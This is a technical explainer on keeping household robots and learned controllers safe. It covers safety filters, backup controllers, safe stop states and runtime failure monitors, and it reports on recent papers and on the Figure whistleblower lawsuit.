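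Limits work best when they fail independently of the controller. Suppose an oven's controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of commanding a dangerous temperature at some point in its life, and the cut-out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is one in a million, which meets even the strictest tolerance in the European Commission's risk grid. But if one in 100 of the controller's failures also disables the cut-out, perhaps because both rely on the same broken sensor, the chance rises to about 1 in 90,000. Giving the cut-out its own cheap sensor can therefore improve safety more than using a much better model in the controller.

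The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lists functions that a robot maker may need, including an emergency stop and limits on speed, force and where the robot may go. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the second edition as a final draft, although ISO had registered it for approval in July 2025. The new edition bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. It also adds information on functional safety, which concerns protective functions that must work when something else fails.

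### How a safety filter works

A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous situation, so it also slows the robot down in an empty room. A safety filter adjusts the limit to the current situation. It sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only when the command would break a rule.

The designer first chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. To keep the robot half a metre from a person, h can be d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition,

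dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a rate constant. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

approach speed ≤ d − 0.5.

The robot may approach at up to 0.7 metres per second when it is 1.2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. If it starts at 1.2 metres and always moves at the speed limit, h, its distance minus half a metre, falls as 0.7e^(−t). The robot is therefore 0.76 metres away after one second and 0.53 metres away after three, and it never reaches half a metre.

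The filter also changes as little of the command as possible. Suppose the robot's hand is 1 metre from a child, and the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the child and 0.6 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the child to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can often steer around someone instead of stopping.

The guarantee depends on d, the distance to the nearest person, being correct. A child might be crouching behind the laundry basket, 0.6 metres from the robot, where the camera can't see. If the nearest person the camera has detected is the child's father, 3 metres away, the filter allows an approach speed of 2.5 metres per second, and the guarantee holds for the father but not for the child.

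Delay and movement also weaken the filter's protection. If the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old and the gap is closing at 0.7 metres per second, the person is 21 cm closer than the reading shows. A designer can subtract 21 cm from each reading as a margin, which lowers the approach speed limit at a reading of 1.2 metres from 0.7 to 0.49 metres per second. The approach speed also includes the person's own movement. If a child 0.7 metres away runs at the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.8 metres per second to stay within the limit, which it may be unable to do.

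### Two tests on real policies

A filter that has to recognise people depends on a person detector, which is usually a neural network that can itself miss people. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by treating every solid thing as an obstacle. Its software divides the workspace into small cubes and uses laser scanners and depth cameras to mark the occupied ones. It then computes a smooth function h that is zero at every surface and positive in free space, and enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever the arm is holding. On a real arm, the VLA π0.5 supplied a new action chunk ten times a second while the filter corrected the commands 150 times a second, so the arm could react to an obstacle partway through a chunk.

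The researchers also tested the filter on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs, with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path. They compared it with *VLSA* (2025), an earlier filter that protects only the gripper, and only from the one obstacle it seems most likely to hit.

| Filter on π0.5 | Finished the task | No collision | Finished without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
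| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

The full filter cut collisions from 76.9% of runs to 8.8%, and much of the reduction came from protecting the held object. The policy completed slightly more tasks overall with the filter than without it, but its success rate on tasks with varied target objects fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. The robot sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. VLSA completed more tasks than the full filter but had three times as many collisions, so the better choice depends on what the robot might hit.

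Colliding in 8.8% of runs is too often if the obstacle is a child, though these scenes were much more crowded with hazards than most kitchen counters. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never detected and to objects slipping in the gripper. They don't claim a guarantee in those cases.

The real arm had two laser scanners and two stereo cameras covering one tabletop, which is more than a home robot is likely to carry. Even with more sensors, the software could fail to protect a child whose fingers are resting on the banana that the robot is about to grasp. The robot has to touch the banana, so the software erases it from the map of obstacles. A learned object detector decides where the banana is, and the software could erase the fingers along with it.

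Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a design that needs less computing power and runs on a laptop. A vision-language model identifies one hazard at the start of a run, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid and tracks it by camera as it moves. In simulation, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, while the share of tasks finished barely changed (62.9% without the filter, 61.4% with it). A collision was any displacement of the hazard by more than a millimetre. The share of runs in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

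A physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The sample is small, but if the filter made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur only about 1% of the time. The arm finished 11 of the runs with the filter and 13 of those without it.

Some of the failures are more worrying than the average results. In six of 624 simulated runs, the model named the wrong object, so the filter protected something harmless. When no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's software executes the policy's original command, so the protection disappears when it is probably needed most.

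*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates hazards from the VLA's own attention, the internal weighting that determines which parts of an image influence its output. This reuses computation the robot has already done, but a filter that depends on the VLA's attention may miss the same child that the VLA misses.

A collision filter also restricts only what h measures, so it would let a robot put a metal tin in the microwave as long as the robot didn't hit the door.

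### Handing over to a simpler controller

When a filter can't find a safe command, something else has to take over. In a Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally runs the machine, and a backup controller can perform only a few basic actions, such as braking in a straight line. The backup is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A switch hands control to the backup before the machine reaches a situation the backup can't handle safely.

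The main difficulty is switching to the backup early enough. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, so it must switch when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.7 metres away. If it switches at 0.6 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second, even if the backup brakes perfectly.

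Switching too early makes the robot keep stopping for things it would have avoided. The switch also needs a rule for giving control back, such as waiting until the obstacle is 1 metre away. Otherwise, the two controllers may alternate several times a second, making the robot jerk.

A learning thermostat already has a backup, because it still contains an ordinary control loop. If the learned component sends an absurd target or none at all, the loop can hold the house at 19 °C. Providing a backup for a humanoid robot is much harder. Figure replaced its hand-written balance code with a neural network, and a maker could in principle keep such code as a backup. But the backup would have to stabilize the robot from whatever posture the learned controller had left it in, possibly on one foot while carrying a laundry basket.

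### A safe state for a heated house

A backup controller also needs a safe state to put the machine in. For an overheating heater, that state is off, but in cold weather, how long the heater can safely stay off depends on how fast the house cools.

Suppose the house loses 200 watts per degree, and it takes 10 kilowatt-hours to warm the building and its contents by one degree. If the heating stops when it is 18 °C inside and −5 °C outside, the indoor temperature after t hours is

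−5 + 23e^(−t/50).

The unheated house reaches 10 °C after about 21 hours and freezing point after about three days, though pipes in the outer walls may freeze sooner. Switching the heating off is therefore a good safe state when a healthy adult is waiting for a repair that afternoon, but a poor one when the resident is frail or the family has just left for a week.

The best safe state also depends on what has failed. If the learned component stops working, the ordinary thermostat can keep controlling the heating. If the temperature sensor fails, the thermostat can't measure the indoor temperature, but it can still run the boiler for 15 minutes in every hour. An 8-kilowatt boiler then supplies 2 kilowatts on average, which keeps the house about 10 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so it is 5 °C inside when it is −5 °C outside, and 20 °C inside when it is 10 °C outside. The pipes don't freeze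 and nobody overheats, but 5 °C is far too cold for a frail resident, so the thermostat also has to alert someone.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Machinery standards define three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

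A category 0 stop would drop a standing humanoid, but a category 1 stop lets it crouch or lie down before the power goes off, as Tau's cleaning robots do on command. If a 30 kg robot first lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 metres to 0.3, the energy a fall could release drops from 265 joules to 88. However, the robot may be unable to do this if the fault is in its legs.

In a category 2 stop, the robot stands still while its motors keep it upright. A humanoid has to keep balancing to stand still, and in Figure's design a learned network does the balancing. The safe state therefore depends on one of the learned components that may have gone wrong.

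Standards bodies have only recently taken up this problem. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap by covering robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft.

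Even when it is finished, the standard won't apply to homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A separate ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set common rules for industrial and service robots, including those used by people of any age or ability, but it was only a working draft in January 2026. For now, a company that sells a two-legged robot to families has to decide largely for itself what counts as a safe stop.

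### The lawsuit against Figure

Outsiders can rarely see how a company makes such decisions. A lawsuit against Figure offers one account, though it is a former employee's side of a dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed several of these safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

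The complaint describes impact tests on Figure 02, the predecessor of the company's current robot. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel measured blows at twenty times the pain threshold and estimated their force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull. By the formula for peak force, the robot would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to reduce such a blow to the pain threshold through speed alone. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

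A strong arm isn't necessarily dangerous if independent limits keep it slow near people, so the more serious allegations for a future buyer are about the protections. Gruendel claims that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because of how it looked. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the complaint also accuses Figure of abandoning safety certification work and having no formal system for tracking near misses. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop.

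Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. According to the complaint, the company said the reason was a "change in direction". Figure later said it had fired him for poor performance, called the allegations falsehoods and promised to discredit them in court. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement as of early December 2026, so both accounts remain untested in court.

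Published test results would settle some of this without a trial. Gruendel had earlier written a post announcing Figure's centre for humanoid safety. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the company planned to issue quarterly reports and test how well its robots recognised people and animals and moved to avoid injuring them.

### When the server is unreachable

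Some machines lose their controller when a distant data centre fails. On 20 October 2025, a large outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, disrupted beds sold by Eight Sleep. The beds have a cover that circulates warm or cool water and software that adjusts the temperature through the night. Owners lost control during the outage because the phone app controlled the bed through the company's servers. Some complained that their beds were too hot or stuck in a raised position.

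Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised, and within days the company released an offline mode. The app can now connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth to turn it on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. This is an improvement, but it helps only someone who wakes up, realises what is wrong and can use a phone. A bed could also protect other sleepers by returning to a neutral temperature after half an hour without contact from the server.

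Designers can give every remote command an expiry time. The server sends "heat to 35 °C for the next 30 minutes" instead of "heat to 35 °C", and renews the command while the connection lasts. If the connection fails, the command expires and a local program takes over. That program has to suit the machine. A heated bed can stop heating, but a house in winter should fall back to a fixed target such as 18 °C.

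A humanoid that loses its connection to its server needs enough software on board to safely put down what it is holding, move away from people and lower itself to the floor. Tau's lie-down command comes from a remote technician, so an outage could block it when it is most needed. A robot should have a physical stop button and a timer that starts the same manoeuvre automatically. The timer should be long enough that the robot doesn't lie down whenever the Wi-Fi drops out for a few seconds.

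## Detecting failures while the robot is working

A safety filter can keep a robot's hand away from a child, but it doesn't detect when the robot is failing at a task such as folding a towel. That requires a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the controller as it works and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The alarm is most useful if it comes before any damage, for example while the robot is still holding a glass it has gripped badly.

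Most monitors compute a score, either many times a second or once per action chunk, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A monitor can miss a run that fails or flag a run that would have succeeded. Researchers often account for both errors with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. A monitor that never raises an alarm flags 0% of failed runs and leaves 100% of successful runs unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

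### Setting the threshold from past runs

A low threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past runs so that the false alarm rate stays below a target, under stated assumptions. An engineer collects successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. For n runs and a target of α, the threshold is the score in position

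(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 successful runs and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If the next successful run is like the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 51 chance, or 3.9%.

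A threshold set from only a few runs can be unreliable. A 5% false alarm target needs at least 19 successful runs, and with 19 or 20 the threshold is the highest score among them. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) had only 20 runs per task to set the threshold, and they warn that a single odd run can raise it so far that a monitor misses many failures. Even with 50 runs, the 3.9% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have collected, and about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose true rate is above 9%.

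The false alarm target doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it. It also applies to each run separately, so a robot that does 20 jobs a day with a 5% false alarm rate interrupts a job that is going well about once a day.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the bound conditional on exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new runs is equally probable. This is roughly true in a laboratory where someone puts the plates back after each attempt, but it stops being true in a home that changes. If an engineer calibrates a robot in September, by December it may be dark at four, a tree may fill half the living room, and the maker may have released a new policy whose scores run higher or lower. The true false alarm rate might then be 5% or 50%, and the calculation would not show which.

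The maker can recalibrate on recent runs, but somebody has to confirm that those runs succeeded. If a silent failure gets into the calibration set, its high score can raise the threshold enough that the detector misses the next failure of the same kind. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes calibration under changing conditions as an open problem.

### Unfamiliar images and features

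The simplest monitors measure how far the current situation is from the training data. They need only successful runs, which is convenient because failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes one such framework from 2025, FAIL-Detect, which trains detectors on the policy's inputs and outputs during successful runs and sets their thresholds by conformal calibration. One of its best detectors is a network that converts the numbers describing an image into random noise, which is unusually large when the image is unfamiliar.

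A cheaper method uses the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is a list of numbers, called features, that the network computes from the current situation, and μ is the average of those features over the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average.

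The covariance matters when features normally move together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of (2, 2) gives a D² of about 4, while (2, −2) gives 80, although both points are the same ordinary distance from the average. The second reading is much more unusual because features this strongly correlated rarely differ by this much.

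Seligmann and colleagues apply this to the features that a VLA computes just before its final layer. After training the VLA, they run all the training data through it once, which takes about an hour, and store the features' average and covariance matrix for each position in the action chunk. While the robot works, the monitor computes D² for every position and uses the largest value as the score. Some VLAs, including π0.5, produce motions by starting from random numbers and refining them, so the same image gives slightly different features each time. The monitor avoids this by always starting from the same random numbers.

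Unfamiliar situations aren't always failures. A new tablecloth can raise the unfamiliarity score without affecting the job, while a cup that misses its saucer by a centimetre may barely change it. Schneider and colleagues therefore measure unfamiliarity separately for pairs of things, such as the gripper and the cup, or the cup and the saucer. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model labels which pairs matter at each stage of successful demonstrations. Small networks learn to reproduce those labels, so the large model doesn't have to run in the home. While the robot is putting the cup down, an odd position relative to the saucer then raises an alarm, but a new tablecloth doesn't. On three real tasks, this method had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best older method tested. That is a clear improvement, but still far too low for a household to rely on.

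Failures are even harder to detect on new tasks. In simulated tests by Park and colleagues with OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA, a Mahalanobis monitor had a balanced accuracy of 67.0% on the tasks it had been set up for and 51.3% on others. The second figure is barely better than chance, probably because everything was unfamiliar, whether or not the robot was succeeding.

### Plans that keep changing

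Many robots carry out only the first part of each action chunk before the policy computes another, so the unused end of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one. The two usually agree when the policy is working well, but when it isn't, one chunk may send the hand to the left of a cup and the next to the right.

Seligmann and colleagues score this disagreement by taking the average gap between the old and new positions planned for the same moments and dividing it by the distance the hand covers in that time. An average gap of 1 cm scores 0.05 if the hand is crossing 20 cm of open counter, but 0.5 if it is moving only 2 cm to line up a plug.

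A single change of plan is often harmless, so the monitor smooths the score:

new score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × latest disagreement.

Suppose the score is normally 0.1 and the threshold is 0.4. One chunk with a disagreement of 1 raises the score only to 0.19. If the disagreement stays at 1, the score passes the threshold on the fourth chunk. The smoothing keeps the alarm from going off at every hesitation. But with one new chunk a second, it also delays a real alarm by about four seconds, and the robot could drop the glass in that time.

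Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, uses a version of this idea that needs more computing. The policy computes many alternative chunks for the same moment, and the monitor compares the whole set with the previous set. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 224 milliseconds for each check, including the policy's own computation, against 67 for π0.5 without a monitor. When Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on a smaller VLA called X-VLA, it caught every failure on one real task and none on the other five. It did considerably better with π0.5. Because a robot can be stuck without moving erratically, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to detect lack of progress.

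VLA-FAIL combines the single-chunk comparison with the Mahalanobis distance and raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues ran each VLA about 80 times on each of six real tasks. The table omits the Cups task, for which the paper prints identical numbers for both VLAs.

| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms |
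|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (high precision) | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Stack T (high precision) | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Drawer (many stages) | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Kitchen (many stages) | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Mixer (depends on the instruction) | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

Several false alarm rates are well above the 5% target, partly because each of the two scores is allowed 5% false alarms, so together they may flag up to 10% of good runs even if the calibration works as intended. Calibrating on only 20 runs also makes the rates vary a lot by chance. Some of the percentages are based on very few successful runs; the 17% for X-VLA on Mixer is probably one run out of six.

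The two scores complement each other. On Blocks with π0.5, where a failing robot tends to jerk about, comparing chunks caught 82% of failures and the Mahalanobis distance only 3%. On Drawer with X-VLA, the chunk comparison caught 40% and the Mahalanobis distance 96%. The distance works better when a robot keeps repeating a useless motion, because each new chunk is then consistent with the last and the chunk comparison misses the failure.

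Neither score helps much if the robot is confidently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues give as examples a robot that stops early and one that ignores its instruction. A robot that smoothly puts a metal tin in the microwave would probably go undetected too. The chunk comparison also needs overlapping chunks, so it can't monitor a robot that carries out every chunk to the end.

### Learning from failed runs

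If a maker has recordings of failures, it can train a classifier to recognise them. SAFE, a monitor from 2025, feeds a VLA's internal features into a small network that outputs the probability of failure. According to Park and colleagues, its weakness is that the recordings are labelled only by whether each run succeeded, so SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the classifier also learns to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure.

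Park and colleagues train their own classifier, Hide-and-Seek, to find the bad moment by itself. The training program takes one failed run and one successful run and compares the highest score in each. It applies a penalty of

max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

If the margin is 0.5 and the highest score is 0.6 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one, the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces the penalty by raising the highest score in the failed run and lowering it in the successful one, without assuming when the failure happened. Another penalty pushes the scores after the steepest rise in a failed run above the scores before it, so the alarm stays on once something has gone wrong.

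On a real arm running π0.5, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 99.2% on cube tasks from its training data and 79.7% on new cube tasks. Hide-and-Seek scored 96.6% and 91.4%. On new kitchen tasks, Hide-and-Seek scored 97.2% and SAFE scored 87.8%. These are among the best published results for monitoring a real robot, and each check takes only about a millisecond. However, these scores are averages over false alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. At the 20% target, a robot doing 20 jobs a day could interrupt four that were going well. A household would want a much stricter threshold, which would raise the alarm later and miss more failures.

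The classifier also depends on the VLA whose features it learned from. When the maker changes the VLA, the same feature may no longer mean the same thing, and engineers have to collect new examples of success and failure. Changes in the home can make the classifier less reliable even if the VLA stays the same. Navasardyan and colleagues report that such classifiers lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions.

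### Predicting the result of a planned motion

A glass that the robot is about to knock over still looks fine in the current image, so Liu and colleagues built ReAP to judge the planned motion as well as the scene. They train it in two stages, using both successful and failed runs.

In the first stage, a network learns to turn camera images into a compact list of numbers describing the scene, and then into a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. This is a crude guess at when things went wrong, but it means nobody has to mark the moment by hand. In the second stage, another network uses the current scene description and the planned motions to predict the description after the robot has carried them out. ReAP applies the first stage's risk calculation to this prediction and raises an alarm if either the present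 or the predicted risk is too high.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the planned motions help the predictor. When they gave it motions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%. The predictor therefore does more than recognise scenes that already look bad.

Across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, ReAP had an average balanced accuracy of 80.0%. Its first alarm in a failed run came 40.5% of the way through on average, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. In a two-minute job, that would be about 49 seconds in. But an early alarm isn't very useful by itself. Another monitor in the same comparison raised its first alarm 16% of the way into failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, so many of its early warnings were little better than guesses.

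On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71.3% for folding cloth, 90.0% for stacking plates and 80.0% for picking up cubes. SAFE scored 68.8%, 89.2% and 68.1%. Cloth may be harder because a bad fold can look much like a good one until late in the job. In these tests, ReAP recorded alarms but didn't change what the robot did, so the results can't show how many failures it would have prevented.

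Foresight, another system from 2026, also monitors predicted futures, using the internal features of a world model. Navasardyan and colleagues report that it adjusts its alarm threshold as it runs, which might help in a home that changes. All such systems predict only a short way ahead. A system that predicts the next second or two can warn that a plate is about to slide off the counter, but not that a wooden bowl will crack in the dishwasher overnight.

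### Asking a vision-language model to judge

A model that knows something about wood and hot water can more easily foresee that a wooden bowl will crack. A vision-language model can also answer questions about images, such as whether the plate is in the rack. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with eight billion weights to answer such questions. To get enough failures, they altered successful runs, for example by pairing a recording of one action with an instruction for another, and built a set of more than 36,000 examples. The trained model, also called Guardian, checks the robot's plan before the robot starts and compares images from before and after each step.

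Guardian judged between 77% and 86% of steps correctly on three collections of recordings it was not trained on. A version that answers directly takes 0.68 seconds, and one that writes out its reasoning first takes 4.3 seconds. Across all the tests, the reasoning raised accuracy on steps from 80% to 83%, which may not justify the delay when a robot is waiting to continue.

Such judges did less well in *FailBench*. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, and Guardian had 63%. Guardian scored 74% and 85% on the two sources from its own developers. On the other eleven it averaged 60%, below the 64% of the general model that Pacaud and colleagues had built it from. The other four specialised judges also did worse than the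 general models they were built from.

One of those judges, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. About 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, and the model labels almost every attempt a failure. On *FailBench*'s more balanced collection, it scores 51%. A buyer who sees a high accuracy figure for a monitor should therefore ask how many of the test runs failed and who recorded them.

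The judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but badly when success depended on whether two things touched or fitted together. On a set of assembly tasks, none exceeded 60%. Many outcomes in the home also depend on contact or fit, such as whether a plug is fully in its socket, a freezer door has sealed, or a hob knob has clicked into the off position. A cheap contact switch may detect these better than a very large model.

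Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind some of the errors made by Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and found that it often assumed the robot had succeeded unless it found proof of failure. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly inside the bowl. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, so they can't say how common this is. Wrong answers also came with longer reasoning than right ones (1,868 characters against 1,464 on average), so letting the model think for longer is unlikely to fix the problem by itself.

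Showing the model a close-up helps a little. In one test, Gemini first marked the part of the image it needed to answer the question, then judged a close-up of that part. Its balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, with 223 wrong answers corrected and 160 correct answers made wrong. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025. However, all the recordings show arms with two-finger grippers at a table, so results could be worse for a humanoid in a dim hallway.

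Using a judge continuously also increases false alarms. Park and colleagues asked a general vision-language model about each moment of a run and counted the run as failed if the model ever answered "failure". Its balanced accuracy was 71.2%, against 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. This rule puts the model at a disadvantage, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of images will flag 63% of good runs if it checks 100 images in each. Asking once, at the end of each step, makes more sense.

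### Speed, training data and blind spots

The table compares the five kinds of monitor. The times are what each check adds to the policy's own computation.

| Monitor | What it reads | Needs failed runs | Added time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar features | The VLA's internal features | No | 1 to 3 ms, together with the chunk comparison | Mistakes in familiar scenes |
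| Changing plans | Overlapping action chunks | No | Almost none for one chunk, about 157 ms for Sentinel's version | Steady, confident mistakes |
| Classifier | The VLA's internal features | Yes | About 1 ms | Failures unlike its examples |
| Outcome prediction | Images and planned motions | Yes | About 10 ms for the image, 14 ms for the prediction | Harm that appears later |
| Vision-language model | Images and the instruction | Not for a general model | 0.7 to 4.3 s | Contact and small gaps |

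The researchers took these measurements on powerful graphics processors, and the computer inside a home robot may be much slower. Even so, the monitor in the last row is so much slower than the others that a maker has to use it differently. If the robot's hand moves at half a metre per second, it travels 7 mm during a 14-millisecond check and more than 2 metres during a 4.3-second one. The slow monitor can't stop the hand from hitting the rack, but it can check that the plate is in the rack before the robot fetches the next one.

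### Why most alarms can be false

The value of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 2% of them. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and falsely flags 5% of the successes, and these rates are better than most of the results above.

- Of the 20 tasks that fail, the monitor catches 18.
- Of the 980 that succeed, it flags 49.
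- It therefore raises 67 alarms, of which 18, or 27%, are real.

At 20 tasks a day, the household would get about four alarms every three days. Nearly three in four would be false, so people may soon stop checking them.

The same monitor would seem excellent on a robot that fails more often. Figure's Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. At that rate, the monitor would raise 396 real alarms and 28 false ones in 1,000 tasks, so 93% would be real. Research papers mostly test monitors on policies with similar failure rates, because they need a large enough sample of failures. As robots improve, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the false alarm rate falls at the same pace. For half the alarms to be real at a 2% failure rate, the monitor could flag no more than 1.8% of successful runs.

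A weaker monitor makes the problem much worse. One that catches 75% of failures and flags 15% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 80%, about the same as ReAP's average in simulation. On the 1,000 tasks, it would raise 162 alarms, 15 of them for actual failures.

Checking each alarm with a slower judge filters out many false alarms but also dismisses some real ones. Suppose the judge is right about 77% of both real and false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It passes on about 14 of the 18 real alarms and 11 of the 49 false ones, so just over half of the remaining 25 are real. But the two monitors together miss six failures, up from two with the first monitor alone. Seligmann and colleagues mention a similar system called FIDeL, in which a vision-language model filters the alarms from a detector of unusual images. This arrangement is reasonable for minor failures,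 such as a badly folded towel. If a failure could hurt someone, the robot should react to the first alarm and use the slower judge only to decide whether it may continue.

### Matching the response to the alarm

Since many alarms are false, the response should cause little disruption when nothing is wrong. As a rough guide, the robot should respond if the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss that responding would prevent, is greater than the loss that responding would cause. Suppose 27% of alarms are real and asking a person takes two minutes. If an ignored failure means five minutes of refolding, asking saves an average of 1.35 minutes of work, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If an ignored failure means an hour of mopping, asking saves about 16 minutes on average, so the robot should ask.

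A robot can easily retry a task when the first attempt has changed little. Pacaud and colleagues measured the effect of retrying with a robot arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit and stacked cups. When the judge reported a failure, the robot made a new plan or repeated the step, up to three times. In half of the attempts, a person disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

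| Judge | Successes in normal attempts | Successes in disturbed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The gain in the disturbed attempts is far too large to be chance, which is encouraging for homes, where people often move things. The gain in normal attempts is less certain because there were only 60 runs. With the general model as judge, the robot did slightly worse in normal attempts than with no judge. That difference could also be chance, but Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. A false alarm can make the robot repeat a finished step, which may undo it. In a home, the robot could add a second dose of detergent to the washing machine for the same reason. Makers should therefore allow automatic retries only for steps that are harmless to repeat.

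Pausing suits an alarm that may clear up by itself, such as an unfamiliar image caused by someone walking past the camera. It also gives a slow judge time to answer. Pausing is a poor choice when waiting makes things worse, such as when a tap is running. Asking for help suits problems that another attempt won't solve, such as telling apart two similar bowls when only one can go in the dishwasher. It works only if somebody is available to answer, so the robot also needs something safe to do while it waits.

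An alarm about balance, hardware or a person in danger should send the robot directly to its safe state. The table lists a possible first response to some common alarms and a second response if the problem remains.

| Alarm | First response | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closed beside a towel | Retry from a new angle | Ask after three attempts |
| The camera image is suddenly unfamiliar | Pause and look again | Ask someone to check the lens and the room |
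| The plan keeps changing while the robot holds a full glass | Put the glass down on the nearest clear surface | Ask |
| The judge can't tell whether the freezer door has sealed | Push the door again | Report the job as unfinished |
| A joint stops following commands | Go to the safe state | Stay there until a person has checked the robot |

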